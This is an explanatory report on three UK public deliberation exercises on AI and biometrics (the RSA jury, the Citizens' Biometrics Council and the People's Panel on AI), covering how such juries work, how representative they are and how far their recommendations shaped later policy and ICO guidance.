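# UK citizens' juries and public panels on AI, 2018 to 2026: the RSA jury, the Citizens' Biometrics Council and the People's Panel on AI

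## How a citizens' jury works and how to judge its influence

Between 2018 and 2023, three British organisations each brought together a small group of members of the public to study a use of artificial intelligence (AI), question experts about it and make recommendations. In 2018 the RSA (the Royal Society for the encouragement of Arts, Manufactures and Commerce) held a jury on automated decision systems, its term for computer systems that make or inform decisions about people, with or without AI. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research institute, ran the Citizens' Biometrics Council on technologies that identify or classify people by traits such as face, voice or gait. In 2023 Connected by Data, which promotes public involvement in decisions about data, ran the People's Panel on AI alongside the UK government's AI Safety Summit.

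All three groups followed, more or less closely, the model of the citizens' jury, in which a small and diverse group of people hears evidence over several days and answers a set question together. Neither the members nor the convenors, the organisations that set the groups up, could pass a law, fine a company or switch off a camera, so others would have to carry out the groups' recommendations.

| | RSA jury | Citizens' Biometrics Council | People's Panel on AI |
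|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 12–13 May, 2 June and 13 October 2018 | February to October 2020 | 31 October to 3 November 2023 |
| Members | 25 to 29 | 50, in Bristol and Manchester | 11 (12 at the first online meeting) |
| Convenor | RSA | Ada Lovelace Institute | Connected by Data |
| Funder | DeepMind, an AI company | Ada Lovelace Institute | Mozilla Foundation; Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery; Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public |
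| Recruiter | Market research company | Market research agency | Sortition Foundation |
| Question | Under what conditions, if any, are automated decision systems appropriate? | What is or isn't OK in the use of biometrics? | What is the panel's verdict on AI, and what should government, industry, civil society and academia do? |
| Output | Conditions for designing, creating and applying such systems (October 2019) | Recommendations under six headings (March 2021) | Seven recommendations (3 November 2023) |

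### From question to verdict

The American Ned Crosby devised the citizens' jury in 1971, while writing a doctoral dissertation on social ethics. He wanted a procedure to get people to reason about public policy with some empathy for one another. Citizens' juries became common in Britain in the late 1990s and early 2000s, but gained a poor reputation for their design and effect, and had almost disappeared by the 2008 financial crisis. In *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter of a 2020 report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Česnulaitytė dates the British revival to the late 2010s, about when the RSA held its jury.

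There are no agreed rules for citizens' juries. The most useful standard for these cases is the list of good practice in *Democratising decisions about technology*, the RSA's 2019 report on its own jury, although that jury departed from the list at several points. According to the list, a jury usually has 12 to 24 members, few enough for everyone to speak, and sits for two to seven days.

The convenor first sets a contested question, which should involve real trade-offs, have no answer settled beforehand and be narrow enough for a few days' work. Jurors are then recruited, usually by random selection adjusted so that the group resembles the population. They hear and question expert witnesses, some of whom explain the subject while others argue a side. Between witnesses the jurors deliberate, discussing what they have learned and hearing one another's reasons, and may change their minds. A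 neutral professional facilitator runs these discussions and makes sure quieter jurors get to speak. Whoever picks the witnesses can bias the result, so an independent advisory group should oversee the choice of witnesses and reading material. Jurors receive a fee, typically £80 to £120 a day plus travel, because otherwise only people who could afford to give up the time would come.

*Citizens' Jury*, a guide by the British public participation organisation Involve, contains a model timetable of four to seven days. Jurors spend the first day on introductions and a briefing, and the next three or four hearing witnesses. They then discuss the evidence in private, reach a conclusion by consensus or vote, and present it in public. Most convenors cannot afford this and hold two-day juries instead, which Involve estimates cost £15,000 to £20,000. Preparation time also varies. Connected by Data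 (2024) designed and delivered its panel in six weeks.

An advisory group can limit witnesses' influence on a jury but cannot remove it. In 2019, Kennedy, Steedman and Jones ran a one-day jury of twelve people, with two of the three researchers as the expert witnesses and the third as facilitator. In *Researching Public Trust in Datafication* (2022), they concluded that their own expertise and manner had shaped what the jurors decided, and that any other experts would have shaped it too. They also cite a jury on explanations of AI decisions, which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, reported on in 2019. The ICO acknowledged that emphasising the accuracy of AI systems and neglecting their limits may have led those jurors to trust the systems and undervalue explanations.

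In the last step, the bodies with authority over the matter are supposed to respond publicly to the jury's report. *Citizens' jury*, Healthcare Improvement Scotland's guide to the method, says the commissioning body must follow the recommendations or explain why it will not. That rule has force when the commissioning body also makes the decision. The OECD's study counted only processes that a public authority had commissioned, and none of the three British cases meets that criterion.

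*How to make a Citizens’ Biometrics Council* (2021) explains that the Ada Lovelace Institute had no remit to enact the members' recommendations and had told them so. The Institute promised only to do its best to make the right organisations pay attention. The Cabinet Office, by contrast, is a government department, and in 2026 it planned a panel of up to 120 people on digital identity. According to its page on the *People’s Panel on Digital ID*, the panel is part of the government's own consultation, and members question the officials responsible for the policy.

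Even a panel inside government only advises. Hintz, Dencik and colleagues (2022), in *Civic Participation in the Datafied Society*, found that deliberative groups on data and AI give citizens no decision-making power. The groups with the most direct effect had often worked on a narrow policy question. A narrow question also makes it easier for the commissioning body to steer the group, and Hintz and colleagues warn that such exercises can legitimise decisions officials have already made.

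### Surveys, focus groups and assemblies

A survey is better than a jury for finding out how many people hold a view. The RSA commissioned one from the polling company YouGov in April 2018, a month before its jury first met. Of the 2,074 adults who took part, 60% opposed automated decisions in recruitment and criminal justice, although only 14% had known about their use in the workplace and 9% about their use in criminal justice. Those figures are a fair estimate of how the British public would have answered a pollster that month. They do not show which safeguards might have changed those answers or what the same people would have thought after a weekend considering the evidence, which a jury is designed to find out.

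Focus groups are closer to a citizens' jury, since people in them talk to each other. But a focus group's organiser wants each person's own opinion, whereas the RSA asked its jurors to answer on behalf of society and to look for common ground. Kennedy and colleagues regard that synthesis of views as the jury's particular strength as a research method, because individual interviews cannot produce it.

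A citizens' assembly has the same phases as a jury but on a larger scale. In the OECD's data, assemblies averaged 90 people and 18.8 days of meetings spread over about eleven months, while juries and panels averaged 34 people and 4.1 days. The Ada Lovelace Institute chose a size in between for the Citizens' Biometrics Council because it judged that a jury might be too small for a subject as broad as biometrics, and that an assembly might lose focus and would have been beyond the institute's means.

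### Who gets a seat

Sortition means choosing people by lottery. In a two-stage version called a civic lottery, the organiser posts 10,000 to 20,000 invitations at random, then draws the members at random from those who accept, in proportions that match the population. Nobody used the civic lottery in the UK before 2019, according to Česnulaitytė. The RSA and the Ada Lovelace Institute instead had market research firms find people who fitted a list of characteristics. Connected by Data used a lottery, but with a narrower pool. The Sortition Foundation, a not-for-profit that specialises in such lotteries, wrote to people on an opt-in list, heard from more than 490 and drew a stratified sample of 12 with a spread of age, sex, ethnicity, place and experience of AI (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1*).

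A purely random draw can leave a minority out of a group this small. If the minority makes up 10% of the population, the probability that *n* independent draws all miss it is 0.9^*n*. That is about 31% for 11 people, the number who finished the 2023 panel, about 5% for 29 and about 0.5% for 50. Quotas prevent this by reserving seats for the minority, such as one in 11 or five in 50, which the organiser fills by drawing at random from its members.

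Quotas fix only how many seats each group gets. Suppose that the same minority divides 60 to 40 in favour of live facial recognition, which police or others use to compare the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist. If the group has one reserved seat, there is a 40% chance that an opponent fills it. If it has five, there is still about a 32% chance that opponents fill at least three. Both figures assume that people who volunteer for several days of discussion think like people who don't, which is doubtful.

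If six of 11 panellists favour a measure, that therefore does not mean 55% of the country does. The organisers agree. Peppin (2021), in *The Citizens’ Biometrics Council*, wrote that such groups can never be statistically representative and should aim instead to reflect the range of views in the population. Connected by Data made a similar point in its chapter of *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, a report by Milltown Partners, which ran the AI Fringe events alongside the summit. Connected by Data conceded that no one group can speak for the whole public and that its own panellists had not agreed on everything. Chwalisz, writing for the OECD, defends the lottery by arguing that random selection with quotas yields a more mixed group than any other way of recruiting and helps keep vested interests from dominating.

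People given reserved seats may still go unheard, because one or two people are easily drowned out in a general discussion. The RSA and the Ada Lovelace Institute each held separate workshops for groups they thought the technology was especially likely to harm.

### Three tests of influence

Each case can be checked for three things. The first is response, or whether a body with the power to act gave a formal response, meaning a public, point-by-point answer to the recommendations. The second is match, or whether later law, guidance or practice corresponded to what the members asked for. The third is contribution, or whether there is evidence that the jury helped to bring about the match.

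Response is the easiest to establish, because a formal response is a public document. It can come without any change in policy, since a minister can answer every recommendation and reject them all. Match takes more work, because researchers have to compare the recommendations with later policy documents and identify which recommendations correspond in wording or intent. Vrydagh (2022), in *Measuring the impact of consultative citizen participation*, warns that this method treats correlation as causation, and his own case shows how misleading that can be.

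In the autumn of 2017 a panel of 40 Brussels residents produced 74 ideas for the region's ten-year transport plan. The final plan contained a match for 55 of them, but Vrydagh found that 44 of the 74 were already in line with what the governing coalition and the responsible minister's party had promised in 2014. The other 30 were new. The plan's first version took up 25 of the 44 in full, but only seven of the 30. Vrydagh also interviewed seven people who had helped organise the panel or follow it up, and one policymaker told him that the content had held no surprises.

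The interviews also revealed an influence that comparing texts would have missed. Much of the press was hostile to the plan's stand against cars, and officials valued the panel as proof that ordinary residents were on their side. A poor match between texts can also hide a panel's influence. The panel wanted a road toll only for drivers from outside Brussels. Officials replaced it with a charge per kilometre for everyone, arguing that European law would not allow the distinction and that local drivers caused much of the traffic. The texts match only partially at best, though officials had plainly considered the panel's idea.

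A match between a jury's recommendations and later law does not show that the jury contributed to the law, because jurors and lawmakers often draw on the same sources. The Citizens' Biometrics Council called for stronger legislation in October 2020. Two months earlier, the Court of Appeal had found "fundamental deficiencies" in the legal framework for police facial recognition, and the ICO and two former commissioners for biometrics and surveillance cameras were also arguing that the law was out of date. Regulators and campaigners were among the Council's witnesses, so the members and the government could have heard the same argument separately. Similarly, when the People's Panel on AI presented its recommendations in 2023, Antony Walker of the trade association TechUK praised the list and added that some of the points were already part of the debate (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin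 5*).

Font et al. (2018) studied what local authorities did with proposals from public participation and found that a proposal's chances depended most on its cost, how far it challenged existing policy and how much support it had inside the authority. Cheap ideas that officials already like tend to survive whoever puts them forward. Because of this selection effect, a match between a request and later policy is stronger evidence of influence when the request was distinctive or officials had been planning something else.

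To establish contribution, Vrydagh recommends recording what decision-makers wanted before the jury met and interviewing them afterwards. A draft that changed after officials had read the recommendations would also be good evidence, as would an acknowledgement from the people who wrote the policy. The Council has such an acknowledgement from the ICO, which consulted its members again in 2022 while preparing guidance on biometrics. The ICO said their views had "helped us in framing what the law expects organisations to do", as quoted in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Listening to the Public* (2023). Because the ICO wrote the guidance, this is stronger evidence than even extensive matches between the wording of the recommendations and the guidance. But a regulator can easily thank participants, and the ICO did not name in that statement any passage that the members had changed.

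Without evidence of this sort, a jury's contribution is unproven, though the jury may still have had an effect. The Ada Lovelace Institute observed in 2021 that such groups tend to make a difference slowly and as one part of a wider change in policy. Influence of that kind is rarely documented.

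## The RSA and DeepMind jury on automated decisions, 2018–19

DeepMind, a sister company of Google, opened a research unit, Ethics & Society, in October 2017. DeepMind (2017) wanted the unit to make ethics part of technologists' work and help people foresee and steer AI's effects on society. The RSA became one of the unit's partners, and DeepMind paid for the RSA's jury on when, if ever, automated decision systems are appropriate.

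The RSA's YouGov survey had already shown that most adults opposed such systems in hiring and criminal justice, and that few knew about them. Only 32% were aware that AI was used to make decisions at all. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the RSA's first report on the project, Balaram, Greenham and Leonard used the survey to pick out issues for the jury.

The jurors came from across England and Wales and varied in age, ethnicity and social background. The RSA aimed for roughly equal numbers of people who felt positive, negative and neutral about technology. The jury met over a weekend in May 2018 and on one Saturday each in June and October, and questioned 24 expert witnesses. Each juror received £175 for the weekend, £80 for the June session and £100 for the October session, plus expenses.

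Before hearing about machines, the jurors discussed how they made their own decisions, such as whether to move an elderly parent into residential care. Some trusted their instincts and others looked for data, but they agreed that no method was foolproof. An adviser from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, then helped explain algorithms by comparing them to recipes. Jurors also tried out the voice assistant Siri and a program that guesses what the user is drawing, and looked at a Harry Potter chapter written with a predictive keyboard. Seeing how hard it was to perfect even one narrow application eased some jurors' fears of more general AI. The jury also heard that experts in 2018 thought systems with the full range of human abilities were at least decades away.

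The RSA held two separate workshops on police use of facial recognition for young people from ethnic minorities, most of them men, because it feared that their experiences would be drowned out in a mixed jury. More than 20 people took part, at Goldsmiths in London in November 2018 and at Hackney Community College in February 2019. Adam Elliott-Cooper, who had worked with community groups that scrutinise the police, helped design the sessions, which also covered stop and search and participants' legal rights. Participants found it easier to speak freely among peers. But the jury had last met in October, so the jurors reached their conclusions without hearing from the people the RSA thought most exposed to the technology.

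### Hiring, health care and policing

The jurors' views depended on who would use a system and what it could do to people. An employment lawyer used the example of hiring, describing software that shortlists applicants and a product called HireVue, which assessed candidates in video interviews by comparing their tone of voice and facial expressions with those of existing staff. Some jurors liked the idea of an assessor that never got tired. Others asked whether a mostly white and male company would end up with a system that favoured white men, and doubted the science behind reading faces.

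The jurors were more favourable towards using such systems for pay rises and promotions, where the alternative was often a line manager's opinion. One woman preferred a computer because she believed her employer was discriminating against her for her age. The lawyer pointed out that a system that helps decide promotions could also help decide dismissals.

The jurors were most receptive to the use of AI in health care. Johan Ordish of the PHG Foundation, a health policy body at Cambridge University, presented InnerEye, software that marks anatomy on CT scans to help specialists find and treat tumours. The jurors already trusted the NHS and its regulators, and they knew it was short of money and staff. They worried more about where patients' data might go, for instance to insurers, than about how the software worked.

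Trust in the NHS cannot be the whole explanation, though. InnerEye assists a specialist who is trying to treat the patient, while a hiring system can turn an applicant away. The RSA later asked the jurors about a hypothetical NHS system that predicted whether a patient would benefit from a treatment, which meant that some patients might lose out. The jurors were much more wary of this system.

For policing, the main example was the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which Durham Constabulary had developed with Cambridge University. HART classed people under arrest as low, moderate or high risk of reoffending, using 34 variables that were mostly about past offending but included gender and postcode. Those at moderate risk could join Checkpoint, a four-month programme that let them avoid prosecution if they kept to its terms. A custody officer saw HART's classification and made the final decision.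 Jurors worried that postcodes would introduce bias, and some doubted that 62% accuracy was good enough. One wondered whether a sergeant doing the checks himself would "come to the same decision as the machine".

The jurors were more hostile to facial recognition, which subjected innocent passers-by to surveillance, than to HART, which could at least keep someone out of court. They worried most that the police were institutionally racist and would use the technology accordingly. "It's not the system that's biased, it's the people operating the system," said one juror. Many in the workshops agreed, and pointed out that even a perfectly accurate system could discriminate if the police put the wrong people on the database. A couple of participants disagreed, arguing that scanning everybody might be fairer than letting officers choose whom to stop.

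### Explanations and safeguards

The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, joined the RSA for a later session on how organisations should explain decisions. The jurors discussed counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have changed the result. For example, a rejected job applicant might learn that another year's experience would have got her an interview, and she could then go and get it. Jurors wanted employers to give such specific feedback in plain language, perhaps with a link to technical details.

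Jurors thought it inappropriate to give a patient the counterfactual explanation that a treatment would have been worthwhile if her genes were different, because she could not change them. They wanted to know which NHS policy lay behind the decision, what other options the patient had and how she could challenge it, and they wanted a person to tell her the decision face to face. Many objected to counterfactual explanations of HART's decisions for the same reason, since nobody can change their criminal record. They wanted to know instead which facts had counted most, and they wanted a right of appeal to a human being.

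The RSA grouped the jurors' conditions by the stage at which they applied:

| Stage | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Design | Training data that represents minorities properly; no collection of unnecessary data; sharing of anonymised data only; protection against hacking; a trained person, not the system, makes the decision |
| Creation | Clear legal responsibility for testing and monitoring; regular audits, including by independent outsiders; a back-up in case of failure; protection for groups that the system might harm |
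| Use | Public information about when and how organisations use a system; a legal right to an explanation; a right of appeal; legal protection against discrimination; staff training; safeguards in proportion to the possible harm; policies to protect people from unemployment |

The jurors liked the idea of outside auditors partly because companies could let them inspect a system without revealing trade secrets to the public. The jurors insisted on a human decision-maker, but otherwise they didn't rule out any use completely. They also didn't set a minimum level of accuracy, although they had argued about one for HART. Later policies could easily match conditions this broad, so a match is weak evidence that the jury influenced them.

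### DeepMind's part and the RSA's

In its final report, the RSA called DeepMind the commissioner of the jury but said the company had played no part in devising or delivering it. Its other descriptions suggest a closer relationship. In announcing the project, the RSA said the two organisations would "co-produce a series of events". When a reader asked how independent the project would be of DeepMind and its parent company, the RSA replied that its own team would run it with an independent advisory board. In October 2019 Singh, the RSA's director of economics, still described the jury as "created in partnership with" DeepMind. The RSA did not explain whether the arrangement had changed or "partnership" meant little more than funding.

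The RSA chose nine advisers, none from DeepMind, who helped it select the witnesses. The jurors' demands for outside audits and new legal duties also show no sign of leniency towards AI companies. The choice of subject is harder to assess. The RSA first announced juries on criminal justice and "democratic debate", citing the use of Facebook data to target voters, but later dropped the second topic. The RSA says it chose automated decisions in consultation with its advisers.

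The RSA's own influence is easier to trace. Its staff summarised each session and the jurors checked the summary at the start of the next, so they could not check the last day's summary in this way. The RSA then wrote the final report itself, although in its own model of good practice jurors usually provide one. The executive summary's short list of conditions omits several from the full list, including the human decision-maker, staff training and protection from unemployment. The executive summary also prints the juror's remark about biased operators twice, under policing and, apparently by mistake, under the NHS.

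The jurors had worried about jobs throughout. When the subject came up, facilitators steered them back to the set question, which the RSA had displayed on the wall. Kennedy and colleagues cite the RSA's admission that organisers often frame such questions from the top down and may miss what matters most to participants.

The warning about the influence of expert witnesses applies here too. The witnesses on HART were the Durham official in charge of it and an academic who had helped write a framework for using such tools. They repeatedly assured jurors that HART only supported officers' decisions. The jurors were then slightly more open to HART than to facial recognition, because they saw it as preventive rather than punitive. Their view may have reflected the tool's merits, the way its manager presented it, or both.

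### What became of the conditions

The RSA had said that organisations with authority typically reply to a jury in public, and it planned an event in autumn 2018 where jurors could hear reactions. There is no known point-by-point reply from DeepMind or the government. The RSA's final report refers readers to DeepMind's account of its involvement but gives only the general address of the company's blog. The RSA later discussed buying AI for the health service with NHSX, at the time the NHS's technology unit, but it consulted health professionals and technology specialists for that project.

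The ICO came closest to acting on what the jurors said. It was already preparing guidance with the Alan Turing Institute on explaining AI decisions. An independent review had recommended such guidance in October 2017, and the government had requested it in April 2018, a month before the jury first met. The guidance would have existed without the RSA, but the jury could still have affected its content.

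In early 2019 the ICO and a patient safety research centre in Manchester held two five-day juries of 18 people each, one in Coventry and one in Manchester. Jurors had to choose between three imaginary systems: one that was 75% accurate and gave a full explanation, one that was 85% accurate and gave a partial explanation, and one that was 95% accurate and gave none (ICO, *Project explAIn Interim report*, 2019). For diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors with patients, most jurors chose the most accurate system. For shortlisting job applicants and selecting offenders for rehabilitation, most gave up some accuracy to get an explanation.

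The RSA's jurors had made much the same distinction between health care and other uses, which makes the finding more credible. But the ICO made its jurors choose between accuracy and explanation, which may have exaggerated the contrast, since a system can sometimes be both accurate and explainable. Some industry representatives who later discussed the results with the ICO doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined being misdiagnosed themselves.

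*Citizens Juries on Explainable AI*, a project page from HeRC, a health research centre in Manchester, records that the juries' results fed into the ICO's guidance. The ICO also wrote that it had refined its plans in response to these juries and its meetings with industry. Those plans included a principle that explanations should suit the context, which the RSA's jurors had also wanted. The RSA project's clearest documented contribution, however, came from its YouGov survey rather than its jury. The ICO credited the RSA for a survey question about how comfortable people were with full automation, which it had put to potential jurors to make sure that their views were as varied as the public's.

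According to Hackston's *Reflecting on the first year of the 'Explaining decisions made with AI' guidance* (2021), the ICO published the guidance in May 2020. It sets out good practice and is not a statutory code (ICO, *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI*). The ICO has since put it under review because of a change in the law.

#### The end of HART

Durham Constabulary stopped using HART in September 2020 (Thompson, 2022, *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*). The force said it took too many resources to constantly update the model and meet legal and ethical oversight requirements. Preliminary results from Geoffrey Barnes, a Cambridge researcher, were also relevant to the juror's question about the sergeant. They showed that HART had been right 53.8% of the time and custody officers 52.2%.

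The campaign group Fair Trials reported in *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI* that the force had assessed 12,200 people, many of them more than once, between 2016 and 2021. The force itself gave an earlier end date. Fair Trials called HART's accuracy no better than flipping a coin, which is unfair because HART sorted people into three groups, so random guessing would have been right only a third of the time. The comparison with officers is more damaging, because HART was only slightly more accurate than they were.

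The official in charge of HART had heard the jurors' objections in person, but there is no evidence that they influenced the decision to drop it. Fair Trials quotes a 2017 study of HART that had already described the worry about postcodes: if police concentrate on high-risk postcodes, they make more arrests there, and the model then rates those postcodes as riskier still. The force could not afford to sustain the oversight that jurors wanted.

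#### Rights against automated decisions

Some of the rights the jurors requested already existed. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) let people contest a decision and ask for human intervention if a computer alone had made it and it had a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced these rules for decisions made on or after 5 February 2026. Organisations now have more freedom to automate significant decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. The ICO, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026), describes this as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

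These safeguards resemble the explanation and appeal the jurors wanted, but they apply only if no human was meaningfully involved in the decision. The jurors wanted a human involved every time, and under these rules an organisation that meaningfully involves one does not have to offer an explanation or an appeal. HART would also have fallen outside the safeguards if the custody officer's part was meaningful. Even for fully automated decisions, police can set the safeguards aside for reasons such as preventing crime, provided a person reconsiders the decision as soon as practicable. The new rules on automated decisions do not require outside audits.

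The ICO's draft guidance on the new rules, published in March 2026, is closer to what the jurors had in mind. According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* (2026), organisations would have to tell people which "specific aspects of their case" had influenced the outcome. Since 12 May 2026 the ICO has also had a duty to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The final guidance had not been published as of August. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) gave 2027 as the earliest likely date for the code to take effect. No known document links the Act or the draft guidance to the RSA's jury, and the rights to contest a decision and to human intervention came from the GDPR.

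The government's algorithmic transparency records, which describe individual tools that public bodies use or are developing, more closely match the jurors' request for public information. In one, Hampshire and Thames Valley Police describe DARAT, a tool for assessing risk in domestic abuse cases. They explain why they consider officers' existing checklist a poor predictor and say they have not yet used DARAT for operational decisions. There is no evidence that the jury contributed to these records either, and they meet only part of its request. One juror said that a man assessed by HART "needs to be told it's an automated system". A record on a government website lets the public know that a tool exists, but a person under arrest is unlikely to look for it.

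## The Citizens' Biometrics Council, 2020–21, and its recall in 2022

In 2019 the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a moratorium on facial recognition, to last until Britain had settled the legal and ethical conditions for using it. That year it also published *Beyond Face Value*, a survey of about 4,000 UK adults. In the survey, 55% wanted the government to limit police use of the technology, and around three quarters were uncomfortable with its use in commercial settings such as supermarkets and recruitment. The institute then set up the Citizens' Biometrics Council to find out which limits people would choose once they knew more about the subject.

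The institute aimed for 60 members, half from around Bristol and half from around Manchester, to avoid a London bias. It looked for a mix of backgrounds and of attitudes to data, and deliberately over-represented groups that biometric systems might harm. Some members dropped out because of the pandemic and others joined, leaving 50 who attended most of the workshops. Hopkins Van Mil, a public dialogue firm, recruited the members and led the discussions.

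Each group was due to meet for three weekends between February and April 2020. When lockdown began in March, Bristol had finished two weekends and Manchester one. Both groups finished on Zoom in September and October, in sessions of up to two hours. Peppin gives a total of 60 hours, presumably for both groups together, since three full weekends would have been only 36 hours per member. Members missed working out ideas together on paper, but some felt more comfortable talking from home.

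Unlike the RSA, the institute held its separate workshops both before and after the main ones. Three groups of seven to 12 people, one each for ethnic minorities, LGBTQI+ people and disabled people, first suggested topics and later commented on the findings. At least one person from each group also sat on the Council. Even so, LGBTQI+ participants pointed out that the Council had talked more about racism than about prejudice against gay and transgender people. Much of the deliberation coincided with the Black Lives Matter protests, but Peppin thought some members' discomfort with discussing anti-LGBTQI+ prejudice might also have contributed.

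### What members asked for

The members themselves came up with the question of which uses of biometrics are acceptable. They answered it in small groups, which wrote 30 recommendations. The whole Council never agreed on a single list, so some recommendations contradict each other, and a recommendation may have had the support of only a few members.

Members wanted new legislation, which one recommendation called "The Biometrics Act 2020", with annual reviews and prison as a possible penalty. Every company using biometrics would need an officer accountable to an ethics committee drawn from across society. They also recommended that the penalty for selling people's data should exceed the profit from selling it. They asked for an independent panel that included members of the public to share the work of drafting the law, which they did not want government or business to lead. They did not want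 anyone to introduce biometrics on a large scale until the law was in place.

The Council's members also thought that too many bodies shared responsibility for oversight. They wanted one independent body to issue licences after checking what data an organisation would collect, why it needed the data and how it would store it. Companies that broke the rules would have to compensate people. The members gave the Financial Conduct Authority as an example of a regulator with "teeth".

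Members wanted private companies to use biometrics only with customers who had explicitly opted in. They also wanted a fair way to opt out more generally, possibly with exceptions for health and national security. A gym or bank would have to destroy a customer's biometric data when the customer left, and companies could not share such data to build a fuller picture of someone. Members considered better security crucial because nobody can change a stolen retinal scan. They also wanted plain information about what data organisations held on them and a way to investigate how it was used.

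One recommendation was for a minimum accuracy of 99% for the police and 95% for everyone else, and another was for 100%. The ICO's *Biometric data guidance* (2024) explains why no system can reach 100%. A system estimates how likely two samples are to come from the same person, so some error always remains. The lower figures are hard to apply without saying which errors count. A system can match the wrong person or fail to match the right one, and a stricter threshold for a match reduces the first error but increases the second. If 10,000 people who are not on a watchlist walk past a camera, a system that is 99% accurate in the sense that it wrongly flags only 1% of them will still give the police 100 false alerts.

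### Where members disagreed

Members saw little controversy in using biometrics to unlock a phone or get money from a bank. They were less sure about a gym that replaced membership cards with facial recognition. One member liked not having to remember a card. Another thought the system saved hardly any time and gave very personal information to an industry with a poor reputation for data security.

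Members were also divided over police use of biometrics. Some said that public safety outweighed individual rights, while one worried about ending up on a watchlist for having gone to an Extinction Rebellion protest. One member wondered whether facial recognition might be less biased than officers carrying out stop and search. Another thought it would do nothing to make young black men trust the police.

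The recommendation on crime prevention reflects these "mixed views". It allows biometrics to be used on crowds, for instance through CCTV outside a railway station, but not on individuals through body-worn cameras, because of the disproportionate effect on ethnic minorities. Members accepted that national security could justify biometrics but wanted the term "national security" properly defined. They opposed any use for social control and were uneasy about immunity passports, which would have linked people's biometrics to their health status.

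Members saw that criminals would opt out of police systems if individual consent were required, so some suggested that broad public approval could replace it where safety was at stake. But members doubted that customers had a real choice if refusing meant waiting in a longer queue or being turned away.

### Did the institute tilt the evidence?

The institute was already campaigning for a pause when it convened the Council. It chose the speakers, prepared the evidence and analysed the discussions, and one of its own researchers was among the 14 speakers. The recommendation against large-scale use before legislation is close to the moratorium the institute wanted. One member found it remarkable that everyone they heard from said the problem "needs to be sorted". This could reflect agreement among experts, the institute's choice of experts, or both.

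The Council had several safeguards. An oversight group advised on topics and evidence, and its members included Lindsey Chiswick, the Metropolitan Police's head of intelligence, and Julie Dawson of Yoti, a biometric technology company. Both also spoke to the Council, as did a campaigner from Big Brother Watch, officials from the ICO and two former commissioners for biometrics and surveillance cameras. A separate firm, Ursus Consulting, evaluated the process. The institute published the recommendations in the members' own words, with minor edits, so readers can compare them with the institute's interpretation.

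Any tilt seems to have been limited, since members accepted uses that a moratorium would have stopped. According to Peppin, they felt that the solution would take more than sweeping bans. The institute had more room to influence the report's emphasis. It condensed the 30 recommendations into three demands: legislation, an oversight body and minimum standards. It also weakened the demand for an oversight body. Members had asked for a single powerful regulator, but the institute thought it more pragmatic to give the job to an existing body, such as the new Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner.

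### The ICO's questions in 2022

In 2022 the ICO was preparing guidance on biometrics and wanted to know whether its plans addressed the Council's concerns. Thirty-two of the original members agreed to return within two days of being invited, and 30 took part and were paid £130 each. They met online three times in November, for five and a half hours altogether. ICO staff presented their plans, and members discussed them in groups of five or six. The members' approval needs some caution because the ICO helped to write the research questions and contributed to the report, and those who came back may have been the most enthusiastic. However, they were also willing to criticise the regulator.

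The Ada Lovelace Institute reported seven findings. Members felt the ICO had taken strong steps towards meeting their recommendations, but they doubted its enforcement powers. One called it "toothless", and others thought a company worth billions would treat a fine of a few million pounds as a business cost. Many still wanted new legislation, and 25 of 29 said binding rules mattered more than guidance. Members also thought the public knew too little about biometrics or the ICO. They worried that consent would mean less as biometrics became harder to avoid, that badly designed systems would exclude disabled people and those without smartphones, and that the law would not keep up with new technology.

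One member's criticism was based partly on the mistaken belief that the guidance would let companies introduce biased systems and correct them later. The law does not allow this.

The institute drew five recommendations for the ICO from these findings:

- Treat the guidance as a first step, improve it using the members' comments, and consider codes of conduct or legal changes later.
- Keep consulting others on biometrics law and argue for what the public wants.
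- Tell the public more about enforcement and people's rights, including through a plain version of the guidance.
- Encourage accessible systems, with alternatives for people who cannot use biometrics or do not consent.
- Do more about ethical and social concerns, and encourage organisations to explain in plain English what they collect, why, and how to opt out.

### What the guidance changed

The ICO published draft guidance in August 2023 and the final version in February 2024. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, organisations will usually need explicit consent to use biometric recognition, and that consent is valid only if people have a "suitable alternative". Members had said much the same about consent. The guidance also covers errors, discrimination and what organisations must tell people. At around the same time, the ICO took the kind of enforcement action members had wanted to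 hear more about, making Serco Leisure stop using facial and fingerprint recognition to check employees' attendance (Slaughter and May, *Who's who*, 2024).

But the guidance explains existing law and good practice, so it could not create the new binding rules that most members preferred. It also does not cover law enforcement, or systems that infer things about people rather than identify them. Members had strongly disliked a video of a system that monitored whether schoolchildren were paying attention. The ICO planned to cover inferences of that sort in separate guidance by the end of 2024.

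It is hard to tell which parts of the guidance the members changed. The ICO later said they had helped it frame the guidance, but much of what they wanted on consent and transparency was already part of data protection law. They also commented before the draft came out, so comparing the draft with the final version would not show their influence. Of the 49 responses to the draft, 31 came from employers, suppliers, and professional or trade associations, and only two from civil society groups. In its summary of those responses, the ICO did not mention the Council and said that changing organisations' legal obligations was up to Parliament. The guidance was still in force in February 2026 but under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act, according to an update to *ICO Unveils Guidance on Lawful Biometric Recognition* (Werner, 2024).

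### The campaign for a new law

While the Council was meeting, the institute also commissioned an independent legal review from the barrister Matthew Ryder. The Ryder Review, published in 2022, concluded that the law on public bodies' use of biometrics was "not fit for purpose" and did not make clear when or how they could use the technology. The institute brought together its survey, the review and the Council's recommendations in *Countermeasures* (2022), which argued for new legislation. It proposed a legal framework in *An Eye on the Future* (2025).

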